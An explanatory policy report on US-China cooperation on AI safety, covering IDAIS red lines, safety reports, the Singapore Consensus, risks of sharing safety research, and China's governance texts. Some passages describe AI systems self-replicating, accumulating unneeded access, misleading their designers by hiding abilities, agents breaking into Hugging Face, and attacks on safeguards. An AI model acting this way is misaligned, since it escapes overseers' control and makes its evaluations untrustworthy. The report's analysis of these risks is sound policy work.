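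A system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless a person explicitly approves and helps. Evaluators can test copying by placing a model on an isolated network with access to its own weights and some spare servers, and seeing whether it gets a copy running. Improvement is harder to test because it includes building a new system of similar or greater ability, which for a frontier model would take a great deal of computing power. It is also unclear whether a model counts as improving itself if it writes much of its successor's code while engineers supervise.

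Under the signatories' rule on power seeking, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". The rule is untestable as written, because the signatories did not define "unduly" and an agent that behaves well in a thousand trials may behave differently when it controls something valuable. Evaluators can still give an agent an ordinary task and record whether it collects passwords, money or permissions it does not need. A narrower rule, such as a ban on an agent granting itself new access rights, would be easy to check.

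**Weapons.** AI systems should not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or help violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Researchers can measure part of this by giving similar tasks to two groups, one with an AI system and one with only the internet. The London signatories wrote that such studies had already found that AI substantially helped people plan virology procedures. That could mean models have crossed the line, but a better plan does not show that someone could make a weapon, and researchers cannot ethically test that by letting participants make one. Nuclear risks are also hard to evaluate because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

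The scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or similar harm. This is the easiest red line to test because the British and American institutes already run models against simulated networks, but there is no agreement on how large a loss counts as "serious". Judging by the Hugging Face break-in, at least one developer's systems may already have crossed this line.

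**Deception.** A system should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four dangers. If it could, its good results on the other tests could not be trusted. Evaluators could train a model to hide an ability and ask a separate team to find it. Finding it would be encouraging, but a model that had learned to hide abilities without anyone intending it might hide them differently.

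All of these tests can prove that a system is able to do something, but if the system fails, that may only mean the evaluators asked in the wrong way. The Venice signatories accepted this limitation when they wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, which is why they also asked for safety cases.

The Beijing wording created another problem because several of the lines forbid an ability. A company whose model could carry out a serious attack would be in breach even if its safeguards had always prevented one. The Shanghai statement instead forbids certain actions. This is easier for companies to accept, since they can keep a capable model if they restrain it, but safety then depends on restraints that users can remove from an open model.

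### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with Bengio as its chair. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the review's advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content.

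The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among its many authors Russell from the American side and Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) from the Chinese side. All four had signed the Ditchley statement. The report assesses evidence and, unlike IDAIS, does not tell governments what to do.

The US government supported the first edition in 2025 but not the second. According to Equitable Futures' blog post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), Bengio said that American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version. He called the decision largely symbolic. American scientists could still contribute, but the decision makes it harder to present the report as a view of the evidence that both governments accept.

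Singapore has brought together many of the same people. Its AI safety institute held a scientific exchange in May 2026, and the steering committee for the resulting report included Russell, Max Tegmark, Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) states that they contributed as individuals. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with no Chinese members, served on the committee alongside Zhou.

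### Signs of influence

The meetings have given the scientists access to officials, especially Chinese ones. On the second day in Beijing, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A press report shared in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted the officials' presence as a tacit endorsement. The group met senior officials in China again in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed in Shanghai, separately met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo.

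IDAIS seems to have had less access in Washington. None of its meetings has taken place in the United States, and the organisers describe no comparable session with American officials at the first four. In Venice the scientists presented their statement to policymakers, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, attended.

International organisations have cited the statements. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists the Ditchley and Beijing statements in its footnotes. The World Economic Forum (2025) linked its own proposal for limits on AI behaviour to the Beijing red lines. These citations show that policy specialists read the statements, but neither organisation can require developers to do anything.

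Similar phrases in Chinese official texts are weaker evidence than they seem. The Ditchley and Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good, meaning that everyone gains when one country makes its systems safer. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI itself an "international public good". That phrase supports an argument for sharing the technology, which is aimed partly at American export controls.

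In a speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure AI is always under human control", DW reported. These measures resemble the Venice proposals. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists hosted by Stanford, noted that this was Xi's first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI, but they were not sure that he meant what safety researchers mean. An essay in the Party's main theory journal a day earlier had used human control in a broader sense that included preserving human judgment and power. China's AI governance initiative of October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting, had also called for AI to remain under human control.

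The connection is firmer at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI that set red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as hacking, self-replication and deception, and it tested 18 leading models against them. Two of the laboratory's scientists had signed the Venice statement, which also proposed combining red lines with early-warning indicators. The laboratory's director had suggested warning lines and red lines two months before Venice, so the idea may have come from the Beijing statement or from elsewhere, but the same people were clearly working on both the Venice statement and the framework.

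The strongest claim about the military talks' influence comes from an anonymous participant quoted by DefenseScoop. He thought AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 Biden-Xi summit without the unofficial dialogues, because officials on both sides first had to become comfortable with the subject. He was in a position to know, but also had a reason to think his work mattered. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier and both countries had just attended the Bletchley summit, so the presidents might well have discussed AI anyway. The unofficial talks more plausibly helped their staff prepare.

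### The objections

Nobody who signs an IDAIS statement can commit a government to anything. Edelman told Hass that Track 2 talks in general can never claim more access than official ones and can only hope to contribute better ideas. The IDAIS organisers have tried to get closer to governments by inviting former officials such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. In February 2026 she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Concordia AI treats the views of such experts as part of the Chinese debate and not as official policy.

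The signatories may not be typical of experts in their own countries. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, most Chinese experts worry more about American sanctions and their country's right to develop AI than about existential risk. The Western participants are no more representative, since Bengio, Hinton and Russell are among the scientists most worried about AI. Their agreement shows that such concerns exist in both countries, but not how common they are.

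It is hard to judge whether the Chinese participants speak freely. Most work for state universities or laboratories, which could punish them for an embarrassing remark. The IDAIS statements from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London do not discuss surveillance, censorship or export controls, and the participants may have avoided those subjects to keep the talks going.

 

There is some evidence that the Chinese scientists are not simply repeating official positions. In London they called for delays to frontier open-weight releases, which would hurt China's leading companies most. In Venice they accepted that mechanisms built into AI chips might one day help to verify an agreement, even though most of those chips would be American designs. Private conversations can also be blunter than the statements. In the military series, a Chinese official once proposed a 75% safety level for weapons. When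 the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The former US official who told the story thought he might have been joking.

That former official also assumes that someone at every meeting is collecting information on the Americans. He doesn't mind, because the Americans want their message to reach Beijing, and it may get there faster through an intelligence report than through a diplomat. Shanahan said he understood why people were cynical about the talks and went into each one with his "eyes wide open".

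This answer is reasonable when the message is that weapons need better testing, but less so when the participants know how to build frontier models. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, warns that unofficial talks could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal what a country's systems can already do. The risk is greater for technical discussions of safety than for a joint statement, because explaining how a safeguard failed can mean explaining how to defeat it. Dong, who works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, suggests in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists in both countries work on independent checks that would not expose a model's weights or a company's trade secrets. Dong concedes that politics would still affect where the red lines go and which test data people trust.

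## Safety research that rivals could share

Scientists from rival countries can sign a statement about the dangers of AI without sharing technical knowledge. Sharing a method that makes AI safer is harder, because the same method may make a rival's models more capable or show how to attack one's own. A good deal of sharing happens anyway through joint papers. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety research and has kept that position, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Most American AI safety research has no foreign co-author.

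### How safety work can help a rival

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and the first model learns to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers developed the method largely to make AI systems do what people want, but it also turned programs that only continued text into assistants companies could sell. OpenAI and other American laboratories published their work on it, and Chinese developers now use RLHF too.

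Research on testing can also improve models' performance as a side effect. To find out how much harm a model could do, evaluators have to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and the developers of some reasoning models have since built in that instruction.

Safety and commercial value overlap a great deal in work on agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the agenda from the May 2026 exchange in Singapore, describes doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the adoption of agents. A company that learned how to stop its agents from obeying instructions hidden in a web page would have a safer product and probably more customers. If it shared the method with Alibaba, it would help a competitor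 overcome the same doubts.

Research on attacks is sensitive for a different reason, because an account of how a safeguard failed can help others defeat it. A 2025 competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. Such a collection could help developers repair those systems, but it could also help a rival misuse them before the repairs were finished.

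The Singapore contributors also warn against "safetywashing", or justifying research as safety work when it brings no net safety benefit. They raise the problem when discussing how to oversee highly capable systems, which Altman also addressed in his Beijing speech. Better oversight methods could also let developers build systems that people themselves can no longer monitor reliably.

Safety research is hardest to share with a rival when it is meant to defend against that rival. The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda with contributors from Tsinghua, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes research on preventing unwanted distillation. Anthropic has published some of how it traced the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it has good reason to withhold the finer details, which both companies could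 use to avoid detection.

How much a company gives up by sharing a safety technique depends on how soon its rival would have found it alone. If a Chinese laboratory would have worked out an American company's technique in three months, the American company gives up a three-month lead in that one technique by sharing it, and the Chinese models are safer for those three months.

### Four risks and four kinds of research

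Existing guidance tells academics to check a foreign partner's identity, employer and possible military ties against government lists. Bucknall and colleagues thought it gave too little help with particular technologies, so they asked which areas of AI safety are risky for rivals to research together. None of the 22 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer, lists a Chinese affiliation, so their view of what Beijing would find too risky is an outsider's.

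Joint safety research between rivals could carry four risks. It might advance AI everywhere, including abilities that both countries fear, which could be a reason not to do some research even alone. It might help a country's rival more than the country itself, which matters mainly to the one that is ahead. It might expose secrets from other fields, because two countries estimating how much damage AI hackers could do would each have to describe the weak points of their own networks. Finally, a partner might act in bad faith, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or using shared computers for something else.

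Bucknall and colleagues then rated four areas in which cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opening for harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
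| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They concluded that verification and protocols suit cooperation best. They considered the other two areas harder but did not advise against them.

Verification did well because it usually confirms a claim that both sides already know about. Confirming that a company trained a model on a particular named dataset would reveal nothing new, unlike finding out what data it used. A method for measuring the computing power used in a training run would not help anyone build a better model either. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a country that helped to write the checking software could plant a flaw that let it fake compliance. The paper suggests developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws. The 2026 calls to slow AI development depend on such checks.

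Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as the safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit. They mostly record what everyone in the field already knows, and writing them doesn't require access to a model. The danger of working on them together is political. Bucknall and colleagues describe cases, which they regard as exceptions, in which Chinese companies and officials pushed favourable standards through the ITU and then enforced them on foreign companies in China.

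One suggested protocol would cover protecting model weights from theft. A standard can specify what secure storage must achieve without revealing how any company does it, much as countries have agreed on international cryptography standards while keeping their own implementations secret. Cooperation here would be awkward because each country probably sees the other's hackers as the most likely thieves.

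The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on what is shared. Testing software such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot carries little risk. A shared computing cluster is much riskier, because researchers could use it to train a dangerous model. American export controls would probably also restrict Chinese scientists' access to a cluster with advanced chips.

The risk of working together on evaluations depends on what they measure. Tests for false or biased content and research on whether test questions appeared in a model's training data reveal no state secrets. Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge draw on specialist information that governments guard, and joint testing may require a company to give a rival access to its model.

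None of the risk ratings is higher than moderate, which may make cooperation look easier than it is. The authors reached them by judgement rather than measurement, and left out most of the research where the dual-use problem is most acute. They cite RLHF as a warning in their introduction, but do not rate cooperation on alignment training. They also did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their list shows where sharing is least risky, which may not be where it would help most.

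### What American and Chinese documents have in common

A joint project must be low-risk, and both countries must want it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in what each country tells its own companies and citizens. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers.

An earlier collection, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), drew partly on joint statements such as those from the Bletchley summit and IDAIS. Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately left out international declarations. A domestic regulation or a company's safety paper is more likely to affect what developers do than a vague declaration that a government may sign with no intention of acting on it.

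In April 2024 the researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, mostly from 2023 or later, and read them in the original languages. The Chinese set included 13 company papers, and the American set only three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers went through each document line by line and marked every passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI, using an adapted version of a classification from Georgetown University. They marked 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese and 189 American.

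Two authors then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled differences in their ratings by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed agreement, moderate if it showed some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different views.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works or decides; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
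| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial projects |

Among AI risks, the United States and China agree most on ordinary product safety. Any government wants AI services to work properly and users to know what they are dealing with, and neither goal has much to do with catastrophe or military rivalry. But the two countries used similar words for rather different things when describing dangerous capabilities, which worry IDAIS scientists most.

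American and Chinese approaches to chemical weapons differ. The test in American documents was whether an AI system helped someone build a weapon more than the internet already did. A Chinese testing programme, run by the think tank behind the companies' 2024 commitments, classified hazardous chemicals as unlawful content, along with gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard, then removed it from a later draft. The Chinese approach leads to testing whether a chatbot refuses forbidden questions, while the American one also requires testing what the model could do if someone got past the refusal.

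The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its risk framework in 2025, so the overlap on dangerous capabilities may now be larger than it was in 2024. The American evidence has dated badly, because about 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025. The authors acknowledge this but argue that some interests, including American influence over technical standards, outlast a change of president.

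They recommended that officials discuss how to evaluate models for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep such models from criminals and terrorists. They wanted separate talks on technical standards to be limited to commercial product safety. The recommendation on evaluations seems to conflict with the other paper, which listed them among the riskier areas to share. But officials could agree on which dangers to test for, and on what results should cause alarm, without showing each other their tests.

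### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first Singapore meeting on 26 April 2025. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while the Chinese participants came mainly from universities and research institutes. By May 2026 the list of contributors also included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The contributors recommended research priorities but made no commitments on their employers' behalf. Few other documents on AI safety have had contributors from so many competing companies.

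Both editions identify "areas of mutual interest", a category based partly on work by Bucknall and colleagues. The 2025 edition defined these as research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. The 2026 edition defines them as areas where collaboration carries minimal risk, and its summary adds an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The newer definition is easier to defend, but it gives companies less reason to share, since sharing can be harmless without being worth the effort.

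Examples of safety research that rivals could share include work on agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk and on chip features that could prove a company was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. The 2026 contributors added the misuse of open models. They also thought the science of keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data was fairly mature, and that developers mainly needed to agree on standards and adopt them. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have an obvious reason to object to such standards.

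The contributors compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information on aviation safety. The comparison works well for a public scare, since passengers who become afraid of flying avoid both companies' aircraft. But aviation authorities also require airlines and manufacturers to report faults and take part in accident investigations, while American and Chinese AI developers have no such common rules.

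According to the 2026 edition, sharing often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". That is hard to reconcile with the edition's own account of agents, in which safety is one of the main things customers are waiting for. The claim is more plausible for thresholds and warnings than for methods that improve a product.

The contributors also found that established methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. If so, a stronger incentive for developers to use those methods would have helped more than a shared discovery.

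### Defining an incident and testing for biological knowledge

The US and Chinese governments could, for example, define a serious AI incident as any event in which an AI system breaks into computers outside its developer's control, or plays a major part in deaths or in losses above a fixed sum. This definition is hypothetical, and the incident channel of September 2026 needs its own definitions.

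The definition contains no training method, so it cannot make anyone's models more capable or help one country more than the other. It specifies outcomes, so neither government has to describe its networks. It also includes no software that could hide a backdoor.

A government could still negotiate in bad faith, for example by setting the sum just above what its own companies' accidents usually cost. Honest negotiators might also disagree, for example about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which would clearly meet the first half of the invented definition but perhaps not the second. If Chinese officials thought of safety partly as control over content, they might want to include a chatbot that spread forbidden political claims, but American officials would be unlikely to agree.

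Reports under the definition would be more sensitive than the definition itself. A useful report shows how capable the system is by explaining what it did, and may expose an unrepaired flaw by explaining how it escaped. The governments could agree on the definition first and then decide how much a report must contain. Bucknall and colleagues see a common definition as a foundation for national monitoring systems that can work together. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories, so they miss incidents that companies keep secret.

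If the governments wanted a shared test for dangerous biological knowledge, evaluators would ask a model a few hundred difficult questions and compare its answers with those of experts. A high score would suggest that the model could help someone cause an outbreak. Such a test is needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and that a major AI-assisted attack may be possible within months or years.

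The test itself does not improve a model, but a government that secretly wanted a model with this knowledge could use the score to measure its progress. Whoever shared the questions would probably also have to share the best techniques for drawing out a model's knowledge, because a weak evaluator would get a falsely reassuring score. Those techniques may also improve performance on harmless tasks.

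The contents are a larger problem. Good questions cover the steps in making a weapon that experts consider hardest, so the questions would reveal those steps and the answers would help someone complete them. The questions and answers might also reveal what a country's defence scientists know or which threats they have overlooked. A leaked copy would be useful to terrorists, whom both governments fear.

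Sharing a test of dangerous knowledge could also spoil it. A developer that had the questions could train its model to refuse or fail them while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact, and the model would then pass without being any safer. Sharing the definition of an incident doesn't carry this risk, because the definition remains useful when everyone knows it.

Too much secrecy also does harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that it can obstruct international cooperation, preparation for epidemics and independent safety research, and recommends proportionate controls on the most dangerous procedures. Rivals could cooperate without revealing their test questions. Both Singapore agendas call for secure systems in which the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test. Early demonstrations suggest this is possible, but each country would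 have to trust the system that ran the test.

A simpler approach would use the Chinese open models. Each country could download the same model, such as GLM-5.3, run its own secret test on it, and tell the other only the result. If one test showed a serious danger and the other did not, officials would know that their standards differed and could ask why. They would still need to keep the results confidential, since criminals could use a high score to choose which model to download.

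The 2026 Singapore contributors want developers to share filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data. These would be harder to handle because someone seeking weapons information could use a precise list of what to remove as a guide to what to look for. The countries might therefore share the general categories and keep the details to themselves.

### The Cold War precedent

Supporters of cooperation often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear weapons safety while aiming those weapons at each other. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without authority from detonating a weapon. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that killed Americans. Bucknall and colleagues, who take the case from the political scientist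 Jeffrey Ding, note that the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on checking arms agreements. In their Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each measured an underground nuclear test at the other's site, which helped to advance limits on testing. The Open Skies Treaty later let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see. Such arrangements can end, however, and the United States left the treaty in 2020, followed by Russia in 2021.

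Bucknall and colleagues also mention large projects that rivals share to spread the cost. The International Space Station is a poor model for the United States and China, because Congress has severely restricted NASA's direct work with China since 2011. Both countries are members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor project in France that is nine years behind schedule.

The nuclear locks are the closest parallel to AI safety research, and the parallel holds in one respect. Soviet leaders wanted to control their own weapons, so they had a reason to use the locks even without inspections or a treaty. Chinese leaders likewise want AI that obeys them, so China would probably be willing to use an alignment method. Critics such as Geoffrey Cain would object to the people the AI obeyed.

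The comparison with nuclear locks fails partly because RLHF changes the model itself and makes it much more useful. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, although a government that trusted its locks might station its weapons in more places. Both superpowers also had large nuclear programmes by the early 1960s, so an American lock could not change which of them had the bomb. American AI companies may lead by only a few months, so a method that saves a rival even one month matters to them.

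The designers of the locks also knew what they wanted to prevent, because nobody disputed what an unauthorised detonation was. For AI, American and Chinese officials would first have to agree on what counts as a dangerous event.

AI differs from nuclear weapons most in who holds the technology. The American and Soviet governments owned all their countries' warheads and could decide to lock them. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, and several Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. The 2025 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities reported that a small amount of further training can undo the best protections against tampering with open models. Even an excellent American safeguard might therefore not last long if Z.ai built it into its next open model.

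## China's position on global AI governance

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has published a series of texts on global AI governance, and in 2026 it founded an international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to promote its approach. The texts contain little technical detail, but they show what Beijing usually asks for when it offers to cooperate. English readers can easily misjudge them because the Chinese word anquan means both "safety" and "security".

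### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection against accidents, and "security" means protection against attackers or hostile states. Chinese speakers use *anquan* for food safety, cybersecurity and national security, and rely on context to show which meaning they intend.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and official English translations have rendered it differently. The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for AI technologies to become more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" and never uses the word "safety". The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English version of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) has "safety, reliability, controllability and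 fairness". The Chinese originals use the same four terms, so someone comparing only the English versions might wrongly conclude that China's concern had shifted from foreign threats to accidents.

The translation of another phrase in the 2023 text is more misleading. The ministry wanted AI to develop "on the premise of ensuring social security", which English readers could take to mean welfare benefits such as pensions. The Chinese phrase means the security of society, including public order.

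Translation into Chinese also loses the distinction between safety and security, because *anquan* can mean either. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the UN's translators rendered as "*anquan*, reliable and trustworthy". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to show that it would concentrate on crime and national security, but the institute's usual Chinese name fitted both English names.

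This ambiguity makes joint statements easier to sign but harder to apply. An American official who agrees to cooperate on AI safety may be thinking of a model that escapes its developer's control. A Chinese official may also be thinking of leaked data, political rumours or dependence on foreign suppliers, because Xi Jinping's national security doctrine covers political, economic and technological threats as well as military ones.

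The dangers listed alongside *anquan* are the best guide to its meaning in a given text. The safety section of the Shanghai Declaration starts with data and privacy, then covers hacking, the manipulation of public opinion, disinformation, and the use of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. The declaration calls for people to supervise AI systems and make the decisions, but it does not mention biological weapons or systems that resist control, the dangers that most worry the IDAIS scientists.

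### What the texts commit China to

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before. On 23 October, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

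The Initiative is a list of suggestions for what "we should" do, so it commits China to little. Its firmest rule requires countries to respect each other's sovereignty and strictly obey local law when they supply AI products abroad. Chinese companies would have to follow European privacy law in Europe, and an American chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese censorship rules. Beijing gives up nothing by accepting this, since it already insists that foreign products in China follow Chinese law.

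The ministry also wrote that developers should ensure AI "always remains under human control", and that major powers should be prudent about military uses. It did not explain how anyone would verify compliance. China supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI, five months after OpenAI's founders proposed an authority with inspectors. The Chinese proposal gave the institution no powers and said it would make decisions by consensus.

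On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need to use the technology. According to New Atlas, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. China had co-sponsored the American AI resolution in March.

Each government had therefore endorsed the other's resolution within four months, but the resolutions emphasised different things. The American resolution emphasised safeguards and human rights, and urged states not to use AI systems that could not comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution emphasised aid, training and a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". American diplomats could read that phrase as a general statement about trade, while Chinese diplomats could read it as a criticism of export controls.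 Both resolutions cover only civilian AI, and neither is legally binding.

In September 2024, China followed up its resolution by promising ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. In December, it and Zambia set up a group of supportive states at the UN. These steps are small, but they are among the few measurable commitments China has made on global AI governance.

The Shanghai Declaration came out on 4 July 2024, at the city's annual World AI Conference. It is worded as an agreement ("we agree", "we resolve", "we decide") but lists no signatories, so it is unclear who undertook to do anything. Cai (2024), of Fudan University in Shanghai, presented it in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* as a way of extending and carrying out the 2023 Initiative. Premier Li Qiang, who opened the conference, made more pointed requests for free trade in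 equipment, stable supply chains and a non-discriminatory environment, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024).

Li presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the following year's conference, on 26 July 2025. Three days earlier, the Trump administration published its own AI plan, which aimed to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The Chinese plan has 13 points on subjects from energy use to technical standards, with one of them devoted to safety.

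That point is more practical than the earlier texts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed risk assessments, testing, traceable services, information-sharing about AI safety threats and the development of emergency responses. China had asked in general terms for something like an incident channel a year before the two governments agreed on one. The plan also encourages leading countries to set up "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", where one country could accept another's test results. American and Chinese testers would first have to look for the same dangers, which they mostly did not do in 2024.

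None of the 13 points has a deadline, a budget or a body responsible for it. In *A new paradigm*, an opinion article for the state newspaper China Daily, Liu (2025) nevertheless called the plan a forward-looking framework that joined principles to institutions and practical steps.

### What stayed the same

China has consistently wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance. In 2023 it supported talks at the UN about a new institution, and in 2024 and 2025 it described the UN as the "main channel". It has a veto in the Security Council, and developing countries are the majority in the General Assembly. China does not belong to smaller groups of rich democracies, such as the G7.

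China's most persistent demand, made in all the texts, is for developing countries to have more say in governance and better access to the technology. The Initiative claims equal rights to develop and use AI for every country, whatever its size, strength or "social system", a term that also covers China's own political system.

China has called for human control of AI less consistently than its officials suggest. It used the phrase explicitly in 2023, and the Shanghai Declaration refers to human "decision-making and supervision". The 2025 plan mentions only "controllability", which could mean control by the state, the company or the user. Xi returned to the stronger wording in July 2026.

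China's support for open models has become more qualified. In 2023 the Foreign Ministry wanted AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". The 2024 declaration does not mention open source. In 2025, when Chinese companies led in open models and had more to lose from misuse, the ministry supported open-source communities but also wanted safety guidelines for them. It also limited the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. This allows Beijing to stop a company from publishing a model it considers dangerous or too valuable to share.

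China opposed technology restrictions in every text, most harshly in 2023, when it condemned "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. In the 2024 and 2025 texts it proposed only to avoid or remove technical barriers. Chinese diplomats may have softened the wording to win other governments' support. In his July 2026 speech, Xi again opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, and opposed putting one country's security above that of others, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

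### What China and the United States signed

The declarations at international meetings show what Beijing will accept from other governments, beyond the preferences set out in Chinese texts. Since 2023 governments have held a series of AI summits, which at first focused on safety, and separate conferences on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. None of the declarations is legally binding.

| Meeting | Declaration | China | United States |
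|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action on military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| AI summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and ministers' statement | Signed neither | Signed both |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action on military AI | Declined | Endorsed |
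| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Declined |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to action on military AI | Declined | Declined |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

At Bletchley, China and the United States both recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. China did not join the second day's agreement, in which Western and allied governments and leading companies planned to test new models together. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration, but China did not. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign its statement, in which governments agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks.

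This is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with the view that China firmly supports AI safety, because IDAIS had called for thresholds in Beijing two months earlier. Part of the explanation may be that South Korea and Britain drafted the statement, and that the smaller leaders' meeting was mostly a gathering of American allies. Two weeks before the summit, China and France had issued a joint declaration on AI governance, which the ITU lists alongside the summit texts.

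China does not always reject the substance of agreements it declines to join. It declined the blueprint on military AI in September 2024 and has never joined the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. But in November 2024, Xi agreed with Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing seems more willing to accept limits on military AI agreed between the two presidents than limits in an American-led declaration.

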